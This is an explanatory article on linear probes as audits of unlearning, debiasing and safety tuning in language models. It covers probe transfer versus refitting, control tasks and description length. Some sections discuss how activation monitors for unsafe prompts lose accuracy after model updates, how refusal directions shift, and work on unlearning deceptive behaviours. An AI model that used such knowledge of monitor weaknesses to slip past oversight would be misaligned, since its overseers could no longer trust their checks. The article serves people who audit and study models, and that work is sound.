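# Linear probes as tests of whether training changed what a model represents

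## What a linear probe measures and what an auditor wants to know

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity predicts some property of the input, such as the gender of a person in a sentence or the city where that person was born. Researchers first used probes to study what each layer of a network learns. Auditors now also use them after a developer has trained a model to forget data, drop a social bias or refuse dangerous requests, because a model can stop giving an answer while still encoding it.

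*Cascade* (2026), a paper on making language models forget, describes a model that had learned the biography of an invented author, Rajeev Majumdar, born in Dhaka, and gave both name and birthplace correctly when asked. After further training meant to erase the biography, the model answered the same question with "Liu Ming" from Beijing. An auditor would want to know whether the model still represents Dhaka as the author's birthplace. The wrong answer is only weak evidence that it doesn't, since even the original model answered "Agatha Christie" and Toronto when the prompt presented the question as a test of memorisation.

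Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, studied the same question under tighter control, using 156 invented people and 12 possible birth cities. Two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, learned the cities of 108 of these people, and Kaleem then tried to make them forget the cities of 48 of the 108. Before unlearning, the models named the right city for all 48. Kaleem compared unlearned models only once accuracy on the 48 had fallen to 0.15 or less (guessing gives 0.083), so judging by their answers, the models appeared to have forgotten the cities.

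### Hidden states and the probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position, drawing on the positions before it. The hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each state, so a ten-token prompt yields 120 hidden states. The output layer multiplies the last layer's state by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

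An auditor has to choose which token position to probe, and the choice can greatly change the result. Kaleem used the state at the last token of prompts such as "[name] was born in the city of", where the city comes next. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on 100,000 invented biographies and used a nearly linear probe to predict each person's attributes at several points in the text. With one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to 100%. With five biographies per person, in varied wording and shuffled order, accuracy was close to 100% immediately after the person's name. An auditor who probed only at the person's name would have reported that the model trained on one biography per person lacked facts it had memorised.

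The method comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who fitted a separate classifier at each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers. (Others had trained classifiers on fixed word vectors a year earlier, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, recounts.) The network stays frozen: the probe has its own weights, and fitting them changes nothing in the model. For a yes-or-no property the probe is logistic regression,

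p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number and p is the predicted probability of "yes". Fitting finds the w and b that maximise the probability of the correct labels in the training examples. This problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. For 12 cities instead of two answers, each city has its own weights and a softmax replaces the sigmoid. The relevant score is on held-out examples, which are not used for fitting.

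Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, everyone came from Paris or Rome, and fitting had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A person with state (2, 1) gets 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and sigmoid(2) = 0.88, so the probe predicts Paris. A person with state (0, 1) gets −2, which gives 0.12 and therefore Rome. Four held-out people might look like this:

| True city | Hidden state | w·h + b | p(Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|
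| Paris | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Paris | (1, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Rome | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Rome | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The probe gets three of the four right. But accuracy depends on the cut-off. Adding 2 to b makes the probe classify all four people as Parisian, which lowers accuracy to one half without changing the order of their scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and 0.5 means no separation. The table has four Paris–Rome pairs and the Parisian scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75, with or without the extra 2. Kaleem also used AUROC to compare whole models, testing whether the 48 people score higher in an unlearned model than in one that never learned about them.

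In the same toy case, the model can lose the ability to answer while the probe score stays the same. Suppose the output layer favours Paris over Rome by 3h₁ − 3, where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in the state. That gives +3 for the state (2, 1) and −3 for (0, 1), so the model answers correctly for both people. Further training could change the rule to 3h₂ − 3, which is 0 for both, and the model would be guessing. The hidden states would be unchanged, so the probe would still return 0.88 and 0.12. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proved a general version of this result under simplifying assumptions. If shifting the hidden state in some direction adds the same amount to every logit, the softmax cancels the shift, so the state can hold plenty of information along that direction without any of it affecting the output. The theorem proves that this can happen,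 but experiments are needed to find out whether a given training method does it, because real training also changes the earlier layers. It could instead move both people's states to (1, 1), where no probe could tell them apart.

### Three kinds of training that auditors check

Unlearning starts from a forget set, the data whose influence the method should remove, and a retain set, the data it should leave intact. The goal, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, put it, is a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would do this but usually costs too much, so developers fine-tune the existing model instead. Three methods recur in the audits:

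- Gradient difference, a baseline in the *TOFU* (2024) benchmark of invented authors, minimises the prediction loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, lowers the probability of each forget-set answer relative to the original model, with a push that fades as the answer becomes unlikely, because an unlimited push soon reduces a model to gibberish.
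- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which came out of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) on hazardous knowledge, drives the hidden states for forget data towards a random direction at one layer and holds those for retain data in place.

Gradient difference and NPO are trained to change output probabilities, so their objectives don't require the hidden states to lose the fact. RMU trains directly on hidden states, so a low probe score at the layer it scrambled is close to what the method was optimising. For an auditor, that score is weaker independent evidence that the fact was removed.

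Debiasing aims to stop a model's decisions from depending on an attribute such as gender. Developers may rebalance the training examples, add a penalty to the loss, or edit the hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one editing method, iterative nullspace projection. This method fits a probe for the attribute, deletes the probe's direction from the states, and repeats with a new probe.

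Safety tuning teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning the developer trains on written examples; *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the usual objective as a weighted sum of two losses, one for refusals to harmful prompts and one for ordinary answers to harmless prompts. The other common method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. Up to a constant factor, the loss for a pair is

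−log sigmoid(β(r_chosen − r_rejected)),

where r is the logarithm of the new model's probability for an answer divided by the original model's, and β sets the scale. Deleting the chosen term leaves NPO. For safety data, the developers behind the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) used a system prompt to draw a refusal out of their own model and made that the chosen answer. As with NPO, the loss depends only on the probabilities of answers.

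### Two companions to the probe

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies the hidden state h at each layer by the model's own output matrix W. The product W·h shows which token the model would rank highest if computation stopped at that layer. Kaleem used the lens to record the log-probability of the correct city after every layer. The lens has no weights to fit, so it cannot learn the answer from the auditor's labels. Its weakness, as Barez and colleagues point out, is that it assumes middle layers store information in the format the output layer uses.

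A relearning test examines the weights instead. The auditor fine-tunes the model on part of the forget set and measures how much of the rest it recovers. Kaleem fine-tuned on half of the 48 people and tested on the other half, then compared the result with a run fine-tuned on people the model had never been trained on. This comparison is needed because any fine-tuning on birth cities could make a model better at the format of the question.

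### Four claims behind "the fact is still there"

An auditor who reports that a fact survives training might mean that the information is present, that it is linearly decodable, that the model uses it, or that further training can recover it. Auditors often conflate these claims, but experiments have shown that some can be true while others are false.

Saying that a property is present in a hidden state is, taken strictly, a very weak claim. Belinkov notes that fitting a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the hidden state and the property, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. By that measure, a hidden state that identifies a person also carries information about the person's city, even if the model never learned it, because someone with a list of names and cities could look it up. Kaleem therefore kept all prompts about a given person on the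 same side of the split, so that each probe had to predict cities for people it had not been fitted on. A probe can pass that test only if the model represents cities similarly across people.

Linear decodability depends more on how information is encoded than on how much there is. Alain and Bengio illustrated this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person could not quickly recognise a lion from them. Later layers of a network cannot add information about the image, yet Alain and Bengio found that probe error in ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 0.94 near the input to 0.31 near the output. A low linear probe score therefore does not show that the information is absent. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders that generate free text from hidden states, and these recovered answers from RMU models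 that had seemed to lack that knowledge when tested with linear classifiers. A high score can also mislead, because the probe may have partly memorised its labels. Researchers check for this with control tasks that use random labels.

A probe can also decode a property that plays no part in the model's answer. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. The information lay along a direction that the output layer did not yet use. To show that a model uses a property, an experimenter has to change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes.

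Recoverability can also differ from decodability. In Kaleem's Qwen3 models, NPO and RMU reduced probe accuracy on the forgotten people to between 0.10 and 0.17, compared with 0.10 in a model that never learned them. Fine-tuning on half of those people still brought back the other half much faster than in the never-taught model. Conversely, further training can fail to recover facts that are in the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography model could recite its training text almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning on questions about half the people, it answered fewer than 10% of questions about the rest.

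### Reading behaviour and probe score together

A basic audit has two results, a change in behaviour and a change in probe score, and so four possible outcomes.

| | Probe score unchanged | Probe score changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour changed** | Suggests suppression: the model no longer expresses something it still encodes. Does not prove that the model uses the encoding, or that the score reflects what it originally learned. | Suggests that training reached the encoding. Does not prove removal: the information may survive at another layer, in nonlinear form, or in weights that relearn quickly. |
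| **Behaviour unchanged** | Suggests that training missed its target. Does not prove that the hidden states are the same, or that other prompts would give the same result. | Suggests that the encoding moved, or that the answer never depended on it. Does not prove that the information is lost. |

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a clear case of changed behaviour with a high probe score. Four unlearning methods cut an image classifier's accuracy on one of ten classes to nearly zero, yet a new linear layer on the frozen network recovered that class with 70 to 83% accuracy. This could mean the class was suppressed rather than erased, but the new layer was trained with labels for the forgotten class and might have identified it from features learned from the other nine. The paper therefore also uses a probe on a retrained network as a baseline, and the 70 to 83% is evidence of suppression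 only to the extent that it exceeds that network's score.

A probe's accuracy can also stay steady while the model's representations change substantially. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), probes still separated two contrasting versions of the same prompts with accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 after one round of training against deceptive behaviour. But at a late layer of one model, QwQ, the average position of one version, measured along the original direction between the two, had moved from +176 to −171.

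The opposite mistake is to read a drop in the probe's score as lost information when the model's answers haven't changed. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature. A probe fitted before fine-tuning would then fail on the new hidden states, even though a probe fitted to those states could still predict the feature.

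## Reusing the old probe or training a new one

An auditor who has probed a model before training can probe it again afterwards in two ways, which can give opposite results. A transferred probe applies the weights w and b that the auditor fitted on the old model to the new model's hidden states, to test whether the property still lies along the old direction. A refitted probe uses new weights trained on the new model's hidden states, to test whether the property lies along any direction.

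### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose that the hidden states for people from Paris lie near (1, 0) and those for people from Rome lie near (−1, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 scores them about +1 and −1 and separates them perfectly. Further training then rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees, moving the clusters to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe's score depends only on the first coordinate, which is now 0 at both centres, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. A refitted probe with w = (0, 1) separates the clusters perfectly again. An auditor who used only the old probe would conclude that the model no longer distinguished the cities, while one who used only the refitted probe would miss the change altogether.

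A rotation by a smaller angle θ multiplies the gap between the old probe's scores for the two centres by cos θ, so a 30-degree rotation reduces the gap by only 13%. At 180 degrees the old probe ranks every Roman above every Parisian, so its AUROC is 0, even though all the information is still there with its sign reversed. Adding (−3, 0) to every hidden state has the same effect as moving the cut-off. The old probe then classifies everyone as Roman, so its accuracy drops to one half while its AUROC stays at 1. Both accuracy and AUROC are therefore worth reporting for a transferred probe.

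One average position isn't enough to tell a reversal from a shift. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, the sign change at a late layer of QwQ also occurred in a second model, R1, where the average for one version of the prompts moved from +210 to −126. The two versions could have swapped sides, or both could have moved the same way. The direction had barely changed at layer 8, an early layer of R1, where the old and new directions had a cosine of 0.95 (1 means they coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular).

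### Changes that a refitted probe cannot see

The rotation is one case of a general result. Suppose training replaces every hidden state h with h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix can undo its effect. Give the new probe the weights w′ = A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of A, and keep b. Then

w′·h′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h.

If training multiplies every representation by an invertible matrix A, changing a probe's weights from w to w′ = A^(−T)w gives every input its old score. For a 90-degree rotation, this turns the weights (1, 0) into (0, 1). If training also adds a constant vector c, changing the bias from b to b − w′·c cancels it. These changes can be reversed, so linear probes on the old and new models can produce the same sets of scores. The lowest loss a new probe can achieve is therefore also the same, provided it is fitted without a penalty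 on the weights.

Lee and Kondor (2026) proved in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models give every token the same logit on every input, an invertible linear map relates their last-layer hidden states. The result requires that both models' hidden states have the same number of dimensions and span the whole space, and that both output matrices have full rank. The map can be a large rotation, so a transferred probe can fail at the last layer even if the model's answers have not changed.

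When A is not invertible, information can be lost. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives an example from systems that turn a hidden state into a text explanation and then reconstruct the state from the text. Training a model to bring its hidden states closer to their reconstructions made even refitted probes less accurate, although the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto concluded that the information was gone, but the refitted probes showed only that it was no longer linearly decodable.

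If the old probe works and the refitted one fails, there is usually a mistake in the refitting. Refitting could produce the old weights again, so an unpenalised new probe can do at least as well as the old one on the new probe's training examples. Common causes are too few examples or too strong a penalty.

### Shrunken hidden states

In practice, probes nearly always have a penalty. A hidden state has thousands of numbers and an auditor may have only a few hundred labelled examples, so a linear boundary can usually separate the training examples perfectly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and there is no best finite w. Scikit-learn, a common Python library, instead minimises

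½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the prediction losses),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and a smaller C shrinks the weights more strongly. This penalty breaks the result of the previous section. If training divides every hidden state by 100, the equivalent probe needs weights 100 times larger, and its penalty is 10,000 times larger.

Suppose a probe is trained on 75 examples at (1, 0) and 25 at (−1, 0), with the library's default of C = 1. It gives the first group a probability of 0.98 and the second 0.06, so it classifies every example correctly. If all the hidden states are divided by 100 and the probe is refitted, the penalty discourages the large weights it now needs, so the fit relies on b, which is not penalized. The probe then gives both groups a probability of about 0.75, the first group's share of the data, and assigns all 100 examples to that group. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, the score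 of a probe with no information. The AUROC is still 1 because the first group's probability remains slightly higher (0.750 versus 0.749), but an auditor who looked only at accuracy would report that the property was gone.

The auditor can fix this by standardising the inputs, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation. The original and shrunken hidden states then become identical. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, standardised the inputs so that no coordinate dominated just because its values were large. A refitted probe should use the new model's means and standard deviations, but a transferred probe should keep the old ones, as Tsatsos's did, because a change of scale is one of the things it is meant to detect.

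Standardising has a limit, because it treats each coordinate separately. Suppose the property lies along the diagonal (1, 1) and training shrinks the hidden states a hundredfold in that direction only. Each coordinate still varies a lot along the other diagonal, so dividing by its standard deviation does little to restore the shrunken signal. Trying several values of C on validation data is a simple way to check for this problem. Real training seems to stretch and squeeze hidden states as well as rotate them. When Dingeto continued training small models, the old probes' performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A fitted map from the new hidden states to the old ones restored it in all nine cases, whereas a map restricted to rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance.

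### Truthfulness and refusal after post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison using base models, which have learned only to predict text, and versions of them that had been through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The main pairs were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each with its developer's Instruct version. The study also included versions with supervised fine-tuning only.

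For truthfulness they used simple statements, such as one placing Paris in France and another placing it in China. Their direction was a difference in means,

t = (mean hidden state of true statements) − (mean hidden state of false statements),

at the last token of the statement, in layer 12 of Llama and layer 13 of Mistral. The probe's probability that a statement is true was sigmoid(h·t). Du and colleagues computed t from five datasets and tested it on a sixth, so the probe had to work on an unfamiliar kind of statement. The directions from the base and post-trained Llama models had high cosine similarity, and the base model's probe was about as accurate on the post-trained models as their own probes were (all figures are percentages):

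| Test dataset | Llama base, own probe | Llama Instruct, own probe | Llama Instruct, base probe | Mistral Instruct, own probe | Mistral Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
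| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

For the Llama version with supervised fine-tuning only, the base probe's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below that of the model's own probe to 2.2 points above it. In Instruct, the base probe did better in 7 of the 12 comparisons, so the accuracy of a model's own probe isn't necessarily an upper limit. The base probe can do better because a difference in means isn't chosen to maximise accuracy, and because the test statements came from a different dataset. On the cities, the base direction scored 81.1% in the base model and 95.9% in Instruct, so post-training had made true and false statements easier to separate along that direction.

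Du and colleagues write that truthfulness probes also transfer from post-trained models back to base models, but they give accuracies only for transfer from base to post-trained. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) offers some support for the reverse. Its probes for truthfulness and sentiment transferred in both directions between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, although through a fitted map rather than unchanged. When Du and colleagues copied hidden states from a base model into its post-trained version, facts almost always carried over, but copying the other way often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

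The result for refusal was different. Du and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction as the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. In Llama, the base model's direction had a very low cosine with those of both post-trained versions. They then added each direction to a model's hidden states on 100 harmless prompts and counted refusals, rather than measuring probe accuracy. Llama Instruct refused all of the prompts with its own direction but only 8% with the base model's. The figures were 75% and 9% for Gemma-2-9B, and 68% and 27% for Qwen-1.5-0.5B. The Llama version trained only with supervised fine-tuning was an exception, refusing 85% of the prompts with the base direction. Du and colleagues suggest that this model may simply be easier to push into refusing.

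Part of the low cosine in Llama may come from how the team read the hidden states. They used the most effective token position for each model, the fourth from the end of the prompt in the base model and the last in Instruct, and formatted the prompts differently for the two. Prompts alone can change a direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, within the same model, truthfulness probes fitted with and without an instruction in the prompt were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers on some factual tasks. When Tsatsos gave the base and Instruct versions of the same Llama model identical text and averaged over the same token positions, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by only 24 degrees, a cosine of 0.91. The finding on refusal holds, because the team used the same position in both versions of Gemma and Qwen and the base directions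 still worked poorly. But an auditor should use the same prompt format and token position for both models when comparing directions.

### Comparing directions or comparing scores

The cosine between two probes' directions is a poor substitute for running the transferred probe. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the second is the same for every input. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) then rank all inputs identically, although their directions are 79 degrees apart. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared probes for different kinds of truthfulness. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a cosine weighted by how much the data vary in each direction explained 98%.

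Tsatsos found the same weak relation when comparing models. Probes for harmful requests transferred from four base models to the developers' instruction-tuned versions and to versions fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by comparable amounts in the versions trained on reasoning output. Without comparisons to unrelated labels, an auditor might mistake a general drift for a change in how the model represents harm.

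Old probes are less reliable for some other properties. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on two instruction-tuned models and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, caused a fall of that size in only about 2%. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes that detected personal information and 8% of tests of those that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones with similar wording. The second task used XSTest, as Tsatsos did, and the two studies agree on it.

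Duan then refitted probes in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the property had mostly survived but the old direction no longer matched it. Duan also tried an intermediate option. This ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fitted a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped states. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the loss or brought AUROC back above 0.70. Maps fitted on deliberately mismatched prompts made the results worse. In an unlearning audit, the prompts for such a map should come from the retain set, because the old hidden states for the forget set still contain the answers and a flexible map could learn to add them to the mapped states.

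A transferred probe also requires the two models to share an origin. A never-taught reference model trained from scratch may arrange its hidden states differently, so the auditor has to refit the probe. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, addressed this by describing each input by its angles to a fixed set of other inputs, which gives every model the same coordinates. On general-knowledge questions with two options, probes that predicted the right answer had an average AUROC of 0.96 both within a model and across models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average fell from 0.89 within a model to 0.73 across models. So even in shared coordinates, a probe can fail to transfer when the property is easy to decode.

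### Detecting that a model was altered

All these probes predict a property of the input. A classifier can also predict which of two models produced a hidden state, which tests whether the models' hidden states differ. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to distinguish unlearned models from the originals, using either the models' written answers or their activations just before the output layer. Accuracy exceeded 90% even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and larger models were easier to detect.

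In these experiments, the forget set consisted of questions about hazardous knowledge, the unrelated prompts were general-knowledge questions, and the unlearning methods were RMU and NPO. Chen and colleagues projected Yi-34B's activations onto their main direction of variation to compare the traces each method left in this 34-billion-parameter model. On unrelated prompts, NPO had visibly shifted the activations in the final layer, while the shift from RMU appeared in an earlier layer.

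A trace like this is not evidence of removal. In the two-city example, suppose training adds (0, 5) to every hidden state. A classifier could identify the altered model every time, but the old probe with w = (1, 0) would still give every person the same score as before. Training might also erase one person's birthplace but leave almost no trace in the hidden states for unrelated prompts. A classifier trained only on original and unlearned models may also be detecting fine-tuning in general. To rule that out, an auditor would need to test it on models fine-tuned for some other purpose.

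Finding out what a developer tried to remove is another separate task. Chen and colleagues treat it as an extension of their method, using the model's output statistics to judge whether a given question belonged to the forget set. Deepak, Mou and colleagues point out that someone may be able to infer the target of unlearning even when no query retrieves the knowledge itself (*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, 2025). For instance, a model's odd responses to a person's name could reveal that the person was in the forget set without revealing where they were born.

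## How much of the score is the probe's own work

A refitted probe learns from the auditor's labels, so some of its accuracy may come from memorising them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether high accuracy shows that hidden states encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. The problem is worse in a before-and-after audit, because training can change how easily a probe memorises labels as well as what the model encodes.

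### Fitting random labels

A straight line can separate two labels on three points in a plane, however the points are labeled, as long as they don't all lie on one line. With four points, some labelings can't be separated, such as when opposite corners of a square share a label. In d dimensions the limit is d + 1 points, provided they are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. A probe fits the labels if w·h + b equals +1 for every "yes" example and −1 for every "no" example. Each example gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, which are the d weights and b. In general position the equations are independent, so up to d + 1 of them have a solution whatever the labels are.

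Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe on it has 4,097 unknowns. A set of 2,000 labelled prompts gives only 2,000 equations, so the probe can fit every label even if the labels are random. Even with 8,194 prompts, twice the number of unknowns, it can fit half of all possible labellings. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence about the model.

### What held-out examples leave open

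Testing on held-out examples detects this kind of fit. If the labels are random, the training labels carry no information about the test labels, so test accuracy falls to chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) ran this check on probes that sorted retrieved evidence into three classes. Accuracy averaged 0.332 over 13 models when the labels were shuffled, close to the 0.333 expected from guessing, and ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the true labels.

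Shuffling can reveal that test labels have leaked into training, but not that a probe has memorised something the training and test examples share. Suppose an auditor has ten prompts about each of 48 people, and uses eight of each person's prompts for training and two for testing. Suppose each person's ten hidden states also lie close together, around a point specific to that person. With GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, a probe can assign any city to any of the 48 points. The test prompts lie near the same points, so the probe will get nearly all of them right, even if the auditor made up the cities. Memorisation depends on the number of people, so writing more prompts about each person doesn't help.

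The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps everything about one person in either the training set or the test set, as Kaleem did. The unit to group by depends on the data. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) split its vocabulary 80/20, so no test word occurred in training. In Llama 2 7B, a direction fitted on isolated words had an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen isolated words and 0.91 on unseen words inside sentences.

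Templates can cause the same problem if they correlate with the labels, for example if most harmful prompts begin with "How do I" and most harmless ones with "What is". An auditor can hold out people and templates together, but this means discarding some prompts. With 48 people and ten templates, holding out 12 people and two templates leaves 288 prompts for training and 24 for testing. The other 168 can't be used because they combine a training person with a test template, or a test person with a training template.

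### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account, and a collection of English sentences in which each word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For every distinct word in the vocabulary they drew a random tag, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the real data. They then gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its context, so "run" might always count as an adverb. Finally they trained the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with the new labels. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Their measure was

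selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer of their own and can draw curved boundaries (all figures are percentages):

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
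| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Compared with the linear probe, the large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so it used nearly all its extra capacity to memorise the random tags. The linear probe also memorised many of them. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the usual way to constrain a probe, but it left the large hidden layer's selectivity at 4.1.

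Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, not that it did. When Hewitt and Liang had probes predict which other word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. A simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%. The extra 3.3 points on the real task may well reflect grammatical information that the simpler probe couldn't extract, and Hewitt and Liang accepted that a researcher might prefer the hidden-layer probe for that reason.

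A negative selectivity can still be informative. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted a probe as correct if the right answer was among its top ten guesses. On a task about the colours of objects, the nonlinear probe for one Llama model scored 0.824, but the task had only about eight colours, so a probe could include them all in its guesses whatever the object was. The control probe scored higher, at 0.882, and the same check overturned apparent successes in all six models.

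### Which unit gets the random label

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. The difficulty is that a control probe can only memorise something that recurs. Hewitt and Liang's control accuracy could be no higher than the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus correct guesses on the rest. If an auditor splits the data by person and also assigns random cities by person, the control score will be at chance because no test person appears in the training data, and selectivity will just be accuracy minus chance.

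Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, ran a control of this sort on five versions of a model that answers questions about images. They gave each of 191 questions its own random answer letter, and each question occurred only once. The random letters were equally likely, but the true answers were A for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23, so always answering A scores 37% rather than 25%. At one of the two positions they tested, the probes scored between 32.5% and 41.9%, about what a probe could score using only the letter frequencies. They concluded that this position held no answer-specific structure. The comparison with 37% supports that conclusion better than their control does.

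The auditor should therefore assign control labels by a feature that still appears on both sides of the split. For prompts about people, that might be the template, a first name or the token's position. If no such feature exists, the auditor can drop the control task and report the grouped accuracy next to the score for always guessing the most common label.

### Description length and compression

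Final accuracy also ignores how many examples a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this by treating a probe as a way to send labels. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. They agree on a kind of probe and a training procedure, and the sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block there is no probe yet, so each of K possible labels costs log₂ K bits. Both sides then train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block, where a label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent, encode the next block, and so on. The total is the online code length,

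L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, the sum runs over all later examples, and p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before example i. Compression compares L with the cost of sending all n labels without a probe:

compression = n log₂ K / L.

Suppose an auditor has 80 people and four possible cities. Without a probe the labels cost 2 bits each, or 160 in total. The probes for a model before and after some further training might do as follows:

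| People in the block | Probe trained on | Bits per label, before | Bits per label, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | nobody | 2 | 2 |
| 11–20 | 10 people | 1 | 2 |
| 21–40 | 20 people | 0.5 | 1 |
| 41–80 | 40 people | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total bits** | | **44** | **64** |

A code length of 1 bit means the probe gave the right city a probability of 0.5, and 0.1 bits means it gave 0.93. Compression falls from 160/44 = 3.6 to 160/64 = 2.5. An ordinary test that trained the probe on the first 40 people and scored it on the other 40 would find no difference between the models. The code lengths show that the probe eventually decodes the cities just as well, but needs more people to learn how.

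The upper limit on compression differs between experiments. In this one it is 8, because the first block always takes 20 bits to encode. Voita and Titov used 0.1% of their data as the first block, so their limit was 1,000. Two compressions are therefore comparable only if they come from the same examples, divided into the same blocks.

Voita and Titov probed the word vectors at the bottom of ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. It scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on control tags, so selectivity was negative. But the description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the control tags, a compression of 29.5 against 16.9. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight, while the description length was always shorter for the real tags. Voita and Titov also tried a second code that directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's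 weights, and it gave similar lengths.

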